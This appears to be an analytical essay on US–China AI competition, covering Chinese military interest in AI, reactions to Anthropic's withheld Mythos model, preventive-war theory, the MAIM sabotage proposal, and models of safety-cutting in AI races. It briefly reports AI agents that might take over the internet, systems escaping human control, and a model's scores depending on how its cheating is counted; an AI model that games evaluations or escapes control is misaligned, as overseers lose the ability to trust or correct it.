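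Procurement notices and research papers show what the PLA wants more clearly than what it has. In November 2024, for example, it issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout for threats together and clear explosives. Reuters, whose review of such documents appeared in Taipei Times (2025), could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled the tender. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defence experts discuss China's difficulties in developing and using military AI.

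Coverage in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's newspaper, gives a rough measure of its interest in AI. The number of articles that mention AI, unmanned systems or "intelligentization" (the Chinese term for building warfare around AI) rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, according to War on the Rocks. The number insisting that human commanders make the final decision also rose, from 45 to 153. War on the Rocks cautions that such texts are evidence of what the PLA allows itself to say publicly.

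*The US Factor* covers only published military articles, which do not represent the PLA's official position. Researchers who want funding may exaggerate America's lead, as the US Air Force exaggerated the Soviet missile force. The leaders' private views are even harder to know. There is no public record of Xi doubting his own policy comparable to the recordings of Kennedy doubting his. In CNAS (2019), an analyst who had met senior Chinese officials and military researchers stressed how much their views differed.

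China could also use AI to assess the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the PLA wants systems that process vast amounts of public information to support strategic decisions. If Chinese leaders come to rely on such systems, an American signal of restraint would have to come through in the systems' summaries as well as convince the leaders themselves.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave a limited version to selected organisations for defensive work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. None was Chinese, and Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China.

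By August, officials in Beijing were worried about what Mythos and other American models could do in cyberspace, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* adds that they saw such models as possible offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic had refused China access for normal purposes. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) notes that China was publicly promoting open AI to the world. These accounts overlap and rely on unnamed sources, so they may amount to a single report.

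Anthropic presented the restriction as a safety measure. To Beijing, it could look as though American companies were repairing their systems with a tool that China could not use and that might one day be used against it. This is a security dilemma even if the partners only fix flaws. China gains something too, because repairs to widely used open-source software protect everyone who installs them. For example, Mythos found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common program for handling video.

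Chinese officials saw American AI as a possible weapon in a rival's hands, but their reported response was restrained. Beijing wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States in September, and it had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers, though it was preparing countermeasures.

Official Chinese comment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or on that summer's security incidents at American AI companies, is much harder to find. The limited comment and the concern about Mythos don't show how well Beijing thinks the American companies can control their own systems.

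### Distrust of American safety proposals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. He wrote that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep its limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them.

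Two days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for the industry. On the day the essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder other countries' innovation.

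Chinese officials could object to a slowdown even if they believed the dangers were real, because the United States would probably keep its lead if both countries slowed down while the chip controls stayed in place. The reaction therefore cannot show how China would respond to a slowdown without the controls. Officials could also reasonably doubt that Washington would honour a slowdown proposed by an American company. American agencies had just accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, and the day after the essay appeared Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

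Some earlier American initiatives did combine safety with rivalry. *The US Factor* cites the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon set up in 2020 to promote responsible military use of AI. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, said it would also help allies counter China's surveillance state.

Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the Chinese and American governments' stated principles for military AI are compatible in spirit. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), he argues that each side still sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to match them, so that both may "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because each country also wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. In Glaser's terms, that would make both countries insecure and greedy, so neither reassurance nor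 threats would be enough alone.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different directions to industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities. On this view, China's main priority is using AI across its economy.

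Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, although both sides can cite the same texts. He argues that the Party wants AGI as a sovereign capability, one that China controls without relying on foreign technology. He sees that goal as compatible with wide use of AI, because deployment brings money and political support while advances in the most capable models lead toward AGI.

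| Text | For AGI as a goal | For deployment first |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Calls for research on general models with strong powers of generalisation | Aims to combine AI with the economy, society and defence, and does not name AGI |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Call for "exploring new paths toward AGI" | Come from a city government and also promote uses such as medicine and finance |
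| Xi's speech to the Politburo, April 2025 | Urges China to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI | Also stresses applications and independence in chips and software |
| "AI+" opinions of the State Council, August 2025 | Put large models and AI agents at the centre of long-term modernisation | Concern the use of AI in industry, consumption and government |

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or AI that is useful for many purposes, and Johnson translates it sometimes as "AGI" and sometimes as "general AI". In 2023, more than 120 companies entered a competition that Inner Mongolia held under that name for practical applications of AI. Local officials may therefore be using the term for ordinary chatbots and factory software.

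Johnson's stronger evidence includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries to build agents with people's core mental abilities. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, gave a full page to an article on AGI and warfare co-written by Hu Xiaofeng, the AlphaGo researcher. The institute and the article show that parts of the state take AGI seriously, but not how much of the state's money or computing power those parts can command.

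His argument is weakest where he infers a goal from a document that does not state it. He concedes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name AGI, and he describes the "AI+" opinions as effectively making "applied AGI" a national benchmark. Since he thinks deployment supports the pursuit of AGI, he can count almost any Chinese investment in AI as evidence for his view. A state project that pooled the country's chips to train one model would be stronger evidence, but Transformer found no sign of one.

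But the lack of such a project doesn't prove that China lacks the ambition. Chinese developers may be concentrating on cheap and widely useful models because they have too few advanced chips to do otherwise. If so, the United States could be mistaking a limit on China's capability for evidence of its intentions, and China might change course once it had the chips.

Even if Johnson is right, wanting AGI as a sovereign capability does not make China an aggressor. A government that feared American control of the technology would want its own AGI, and so would one that hoped to dominate others.

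## When would fear of a rival's AI lead to an attack?

A government would have most reason to attack a rival's AI programme if it thought that AI was about to give the rival a large and lasting advantage, and that an attack could prevent this without unacceptable consequences for itself. Few governments are likely to hold all of these beliefs, and the public record up to the autumn of 2026 contains no such attack. But a government could have reason to attack even if the rival were peaceful and the government had estimated its capabilities accurately, because it could fear what the rival would do once stronger.

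### Why the two sides may fail to strike a bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) noted that most formal work on war blames poor information for the failure to reach such a bargain. Each government knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate it. Powell explains that a government that offers more is more likely to avoid war but may give away more than it had to. Better intelligence would prevent many wars caused by poor information.

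Powell thought this explanation accounted poorly for long wars and misread some historical cases. He put more weight on the commitment problem, which arises when both sides would gain from a promise but know that one of them will later have no reason to keep it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the usual case. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept. Both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

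Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something that yields 100 a year for two years. If they fight, the winner takes everything that remains and each side loses 10. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year, and that chance will fall to 20 percent next year, when its rival will have a powerful AI system.

| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
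|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 |
| Peace, and the rising state keeps a promise to hand over 60 next year | 100 + 60 = 160 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| Peace, and the rising state hands over only what it must next year | 100 + 10 = 110 | 0 + 90 = 90 |

Both states would do better if the rising state kept its promise than if they fought. But by next year, fighting would get the declining state only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the rising state could offer it 10 and keep the other 90. The rising state can't make up for this by giving more this year, because it has already given all 100. The declining state attacks because it expects 150 from attacking now and only 110 from waiting, 100 this year and 10 next year.

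The size of the shift matters. In this example, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 60 percent. If its chance fell only to 70 percent, fighting next year would be worth 60 to it and peace could bring it 160 in total, so it would have no reason to attack. Speed also matters, because a slow decline gives the rising state many years to make up for each small loss with a concession.

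The declining state bases this calculation on its own forecast, which can be wrong. If the rival's AI project is going to fail, the balance will not change, so peace could have brought the declining state up to 170, and its attack is a mistake that hurts both sides. The declining state may attack even if it thinks the project will probably fail. If x is the probability it gives to the project succeeding, peace is worth at most 170 − 60x, which is less than 150 whenever x is above one-third.

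Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations: when striking first brings a military advantage, and when the thing in dispute is a source of future power. In all three, a large and rapid shift in power makes promises unreliable. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later pointed out that shifts of this size usually come from a state's decision to invest in weapons. A rival that can see the investment may be able to deter it by threatening to attack, and several proposals about AI depend on this.

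### What a government would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined the politics of AGI and left aside whether it is technically near. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they think the danger depends on.

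The first factor is how much leaders expect AI to shift the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these gains to come quickly and to last for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. In 2016, the Chinese military researcher Hu Xiaofeng already held part of the belief that Burdette and Demelash describe. He feared that a country left behind in AI might never recover, but he used this to argue for research, not for an attack.

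Leaders must also think force would work. A strike on data centres would destroy chips, but the rival would keep its researchers and methods, and it could copy a finished model to another site. An attack might therefore delay the rival by a year or two. Truman had the same difficulty in 1949, when bombing could not have removed what Soviet scientists knew. Force looks more effective if progress depends on a few enormous data centres that take years to replace.

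If war is costly enough, a declining state can do better by accepting its decline than by attacking. If the cost of war in the example above were 80 for each side in both years, as it might be if both had nuclear weapons, attacking now would be worth 160 − 80 = 80 to the declining state. By keeping the peace, it could get 100 this year and perhaps nothing next year, when it would be too weak to gain from fighting.

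The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including war and any excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. The government's image of its rival affects this variable most. The declining state in the example attacks because it expects to get 10 next year. If it were confident that the rival would voluntarily give it 60, it would not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because it did not expect the Americans to use their strength against its vital interests.

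These variables resemble the three beliefs that Jervis thought make a country likely to strike. He suspected that leaders who hold one such belief tend to hold the others, which would make an attack more likely than if the beliefs were independent. Suppose a leader has a one in four chance of holding each of the four beliefs in the RAND framework. If the beliefs were independent, the chance of holding all four would be 1 in 256. If holding the first raised the chance of holding each of the others to one in two, it would be 1 in 32.

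Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, largely because all these conditions would have to hold at once. An attack would also be self-defeating if it led to a general war as bad as the defeat it was meant to prevent. In a passage that Clark quotes, they write that leaders might still "roll the iron dice" if they believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could use force without escalation to general war.

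*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, as an earlier version of the paper did, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A country that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, and it might have new weapons that made an attack easier. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast, although it seems to have more to fear. The United States, however, had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and let it lapse without attacking the Soviet bomb programme.

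### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other writers expect rivals to use force much more readily. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They predicted that if any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage it, and that fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even if struck first.

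Their reasoning gives almost no role to the rival's intentions. A state that loses control of a superintelligent system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control of it can dominate everyone, so its rivals have reason to stop it in either case. They expect governments to start with the least visible measures and go further when these fail:

- Spying on the rival's projects to learn how advanced they are.
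- Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run so that the finished model performs badly.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the AI powers, and they also recommend it as a way to keep the peace. The recommendation depends on data centres staying vulnerable, because a state that could protect its project completely would have nothing to fear from racing.

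The forecast holds only if a rival expects superintelligence to leave it helpless, is able and willing to sabotage the project, and faces a leader who will back down. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, supports some of this. If AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond, but a sudden jump might catch it unawares. China might also be unable to see inside a secret programme. IAPS doubts that even a superintelligent system could easily disable another country's nuclear weapons, since governments can disconnect the systems that control them from outside networks. If that is right, a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal has less reason to panic.

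A RAND model comes closer to the MAIM forecast. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the United States and China as a series of games, and in the basic version the two sides end up sabotaging each other. When he adds dangers that threaten both, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation against the spread of the technology becomes possible. These results depend on assumed payoffs, and the model cannot show that leaders in Washington and Beijing see the payoffs that way, which is the question in dispute.

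### Would a threat to attack keep the peace?

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, gives the fullest reply to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which repeats several objections he and two colleagues had made earlier. He argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. METR's results for a single model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating, which suggests that agreeing on a threshold would be hard.

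His most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other's AI with an intensity "verging on paranoia", ready to attack over ambiguous signs. He also thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the nuclear precedent. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

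Mazarr's point about the hundreds of targets applies best to physical strikes. A hacker would not need to reach hundreds of sites to spoil one training run, and perhaps nobody could prove who did it. But sabotage that nobody notices cannot deter anyone, because the victim will blame its own engineers and try again. The attacker has to choose between hiding its role and using the damage as a warning.

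Mazarr also disputes the assumption that AI will advance in a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and along several technical routes. Discoveries would still have to be validated and goods manufactured. He therefore thinks that no country would suddenly gain mastery over its rival, and that power would shift too gradually to justify an attack. However, he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as the facts. Leaders who expect a sudden leap may act on that expectation even if he is right.

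In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even a sudden leap in AI would not be decisive against a nuclear power. To escape retaliation, a state would need to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. It could not test either under real conditions, and the enemy could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and new ways of delivering its weapons. A country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

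If Fearon is right, a declining state would not have to fear the worst outcome, but it would still have reason to fear economic domination, or demands too small to be worth a nuclear war. He thinks the greater dangers from AGI are that small groups could obtain weapons of mass destruction and that hostile propaganda could break down social cohesion. Rendall and colleagues cite two writers who are more sceptical that anyone can know whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that people speculating about this may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A nervous government would find this doubt hard to dismiss, although it is no more a reason to attack than to wait.

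In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the risks of a faster race. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed leads developers to neglect safety, and he warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Powell's argument supports Brundage, because concessions cannot offset fast shifts in power. Kreps's proposal would mainly help when governments misjudge each other, and would help less if both could see clearly that one of them was about to fall far behind.

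### Riding out the transition

Most of the critics would prefer to make attacks pointless. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme into three groups. A government can protect the programme so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because it is obvious who launched a missile at a data centre but may not be clear who carried out a cyberattack or assassinated a researcher.

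*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the protective approach. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough force left to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders with choices, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

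Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres if AGI turns out to depend on very large computing sites. Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI, close monitoring of foreign progress, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He would also prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism and infrastructure failures, because he thinks a series of smaller disasters is more likely than one sudden shift in power.

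Resilience fits the RAND framework well because it lowers the expected effectiveness of an attack. A country that can survive its rival's new weapons also has less reason to fear being overtaken. Resilience has an advantage over any strategy that relies on promises, because a country can start building it without its rival's agreement.

Protecting the data centres could, however, create a commitment problem of its own. If a government starts moving its AI work into bunkers that will take three years to finish, a rival that fears the work may conclude that it has to decide at once whether to attack, because it won't be able to later. The rival may also wonder why a peaceful programme needs bunkers. In Glaser's account, defensive forces reassured others because they were of little use for attack, but a protected data centre could still train a model for offensive cyber operations. Dispersal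 through ordinary commercial building would probably cause less alarm, since companies have their own reasons for using many sites.

Mazarr's plan to avoid falling behind has a similar weakness. He means it to calm American fears, but China could see the investment it calls for as an attempt to pull further ahead, especially if Washington describes it that way.

Most of this literature comes from RAND or from authors RAND commissioned, and Mueller wrote or co-wrote several of the papers. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. None of these writers had access to what Chinese leaders say in private about attacking American AI.

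### Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a preventive attack will happen soon. Superintelligence does not exist yet, policymakers have no experience of it, and many of them are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who dismisses it will not risk a war over it. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they warn that the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control.

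Clark points out that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. He expects most people to favour telling them, but takes the RAND findings as a sign that this is open to dispute.

Leaders' ignorance of superintelligence also seems an unreliable protection against an attack. DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 each changed Washington's view of China within days. A leader who had ignored superintelligence for years might start to believe in it after a rival's demonstration, with little time left to check the evidence or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues think governments might be prepared to risk nuclear war if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

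Whether fear of a rival's AI leads to an attack depends heavily on what a leader believes about superintelligence. A leader who thinks the first country to build it will control the world has a reason to race or to attack. One who thinks nobody could control it has less reason to want it, and could explain to a rival why both should stop. But fear of losing control can also encourage an attack, because a government convinced that its rival's reckless project threatened everyone might feel more justified in destroying it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use both beliefs to support the threat of sabotage.

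### What 2026 shows

The United States and China each became more alarmed about the other's AI during 2026. American officials said China was closing the gap, and officials in Beijing reportedly saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a possible weapon. The two governments responded with export controls, blacklists, faster military adoption of AI, accusations and an agreement to hold talks. Neither is publicly known to have attacked the other's AI programme.

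Spying, the first step that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, is certainly under way, since Trump's June memorandum ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI. Few governments are likely to publish a plainer bid for superiority than that memorandum, yet no Chinese sabotage is known to have followed. That counts somewhat against MAIM as a description of how governments already behave. Its supporters could reply that a policy document is not a superintelligence project, or that covert sabotage would not be public.

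The RAND framework suggests several reasons why there has been no attack. The best American and Chinese models were months apart, which does not look like a permanent advantage. Both countries have nuclear weapons and many data centres. Washington could also slow China by refusing to sell it chips, gaining some of the benefit of an attack at much lower risk. Mazarr thinks there was no attack because neither side saw a decisive moment coming. In his reading, American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

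One year is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If leaders held back because they did not expect AI to be decisive, a convincing demonstration could change their minds. It would matter less if they held back because a war would be ruinous, unless it also persuaded them that AI could protect them from retaliation.

Fear of a rival's AI could also contribute to a war that starts over something else. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race makes a crisis there more likely to end in war. Taiwan fits Powell's case of a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. The more each government believes that AI will decide the future balance of power, the harder it becomes for either to give way over Taiwan.

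## What changes when a rival's AI programme is hidden?

A government that cannot see a rival's AI programme has trouble threatening it, bargaining over it or knowing how much to fear it. Attacking particular sites and agreeing on limits become harder, but the government can still arm, protect its own systems and restrict what the rival can buy. Openness can prevent a war that would start from a misjudgment, but two rivals who learn that they are almost level may take more risks to get ahead.

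### Why states hide or show a capability

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not told the Americans about it. Green and Long (2017) use the film in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* to introduce what they call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an enemy learns about them.

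Unlike a tank, a method of disabling a missile's electronics may stop working once the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can repair the weakness it exploits. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet nuclear missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviets would not build quieter ones. A spy ring told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability they had lost.

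A government that hides such a capability gets no deterrence from it. If it merely claims to have the capability, the rival may suspect a bluff. A demonstration will convince the rival, but the rival will then start work on a countermeasure. According to Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the choice depends partly on whether the capability is unique and how well the rival could respond. A government is more likely to reveal a capability it could replace, especially if it doubts that the rival can counter it.

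Two American decisions from the 1980s fit this account. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence messages to prove that Moscow was lying about it. That revealed how the Americans listened, but they had other methods, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedure. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The United States gave the Soviets no hint of this programme, apparently because they could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

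A government can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real but feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks China does something similar with its new destroyers, which look formidable but whose quality outsiders cannot judge.

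A government can also reveal a weapon to manipulate a rival. War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 aircraft among the American disclosures that made the Soviets doubt their own forces or waste resources. A government that sees a rival's new system should therefore ask why the rival chose to show it.

### Unreleased models and bluffs

AI includes both kinds of capability. A language model, like the tank, still works after a rival learns that it exists. The software flaws that a model finds are more like CANOPY WING, because the software's owners can fix them once they know about them. A government with a model that is good at hacking therefore has reason to advertise the model's general skill and hide the flaws it has found.

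Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview put Chinese officials in a similar position, because they could learn that the capability existed but could not test it. Withholding a model also stops rivals from distilling it. But an announcement alone can help them, because they learn from it that the goal is achievable. Chinese military researchers had already reacted strongly to AlphaGo's victories.

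Claims about an unreleased model are easy to make and hard for outsiders to check. American satellites eventually exposed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, but no photograph can show how well a model reasons. An AI developer trying to impress investors may also exaggerate an unreleased model and unintentionally alarm a foreign government, which then has to judge whether the claim is true.

A government facing a hidden programme should discount its fears a little, because secrecy makes a weapon less useful to its owner. Holmes points out that forces which never practise with a secret weapon will probably use it badly, and that it may not work at all. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many participants lack clearance for the secret programmes, so the programmes appear as what one wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Likewise, if few officers may know about a secret AI model,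 few can plan operations around it, and its owner will get less from it than its test scores suggest. The discount should be smallest for cyberattacks, because a small team can carry them out.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which better information about a rival can raise the danger. The danger they had in mind is an accident rather than a war: a developer in a hurry neglects safety and builds an AI system that causes a disaster. Their model has these parts:

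- There are n teams. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

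A large µ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors then worked out the safety level from which no team would gain by departing alone, which depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take bigger gambles.
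- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, whose capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8, and suppose each knows both numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.7. The weaker team would then cut its own safety to just under 0.1 to beat that score, because it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, which raises its score to 0.8. The weaker team cannot beat that even by abandoning all precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

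If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose a safety level of 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent. If the capabilities were instead 1.8 and 0.3, a leader who knew both could choose complete safety, while one who knew only its own would choose 0.9.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
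|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Openness makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. In this example it raises the average risk, but that result depends on the values chosen. If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ to 1, so that skipping precautions helps a team relatively more, openness lowers the average risk from 56 percent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42 percent, when each knows both teams' capabilities.

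Complete ignorance is the safest condition in these examples, but also the least realistic. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that AI research in 2013 came close to it, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now. Miles Brundage writes in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that developers have learned to rely on large amounts of computing power and data, so a company has a better idea of what its resources will achieve.

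#### Luck and close races

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. With two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, meaning how reliably a lead turns into victory. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.4, a state wins 60 percent of the time if m is 1 and 92 percent of the time if m is 6.

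When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a state very little, so neither side cuts much. Openness also lets unequal rivals see that they need not compete so hard. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plotted, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when m was above about 6. They therefore disagree with the simple reading of Armstrong's result, that secrecy between bitter rivals is safer.

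Which case fits AI depends on how governments think progress happens. If they think AGI will come from steadily adding computing power, the country with more chips looks almost certain to get there first, and m is high. If they think it needs a discovery nobody can predict, m is low. Beliefs about how predictable progress was also changed during the making of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they could forecast how long the work would take, and they put far more money into it.

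Both models at first assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also let the loser's tests endanger everyone, and found that states then took fewer precautions. When neither side knows any capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides' tests contribute equally to the risk, safety can fall by half. The assumption that the loser can also cause a disaster probably fits AI, since companies that are behind also run powerful systems.

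The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and his co-authors contrast the public launch of Sputnik, which made the Americans hurry their own satellite, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But its neighbours were hardly able to build a bomb, so secrecy may have had little to do with their restraint. They also cite the missile gap, but that error mainly led to a larger arsenal, whereas the danger in their model is an accident.

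### The uncertain years before AGI

Neither model includes the possibility of war between the rivals. Kreps worries mainly about war, so she values openness more. She compares the uncertain years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

In the faster and more open race that she favours, governments would see published test results, the scale of training and some facts about each model, while companies kept their designs and data private. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival might interpret a blockade or a sanction, using simulations that each country built itself under shared rules. She concedes that such systems could make errors that grow from one step of a decision to the next.

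Most of the benefit Kreps describes comes from openness, which a government could offer however fast it develops AI. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period but make it more uncertain. The case for speed also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps thinks it may take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long dangerous period to shorten. Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period is already nearly over, and going faster would mostly mean less safety work.

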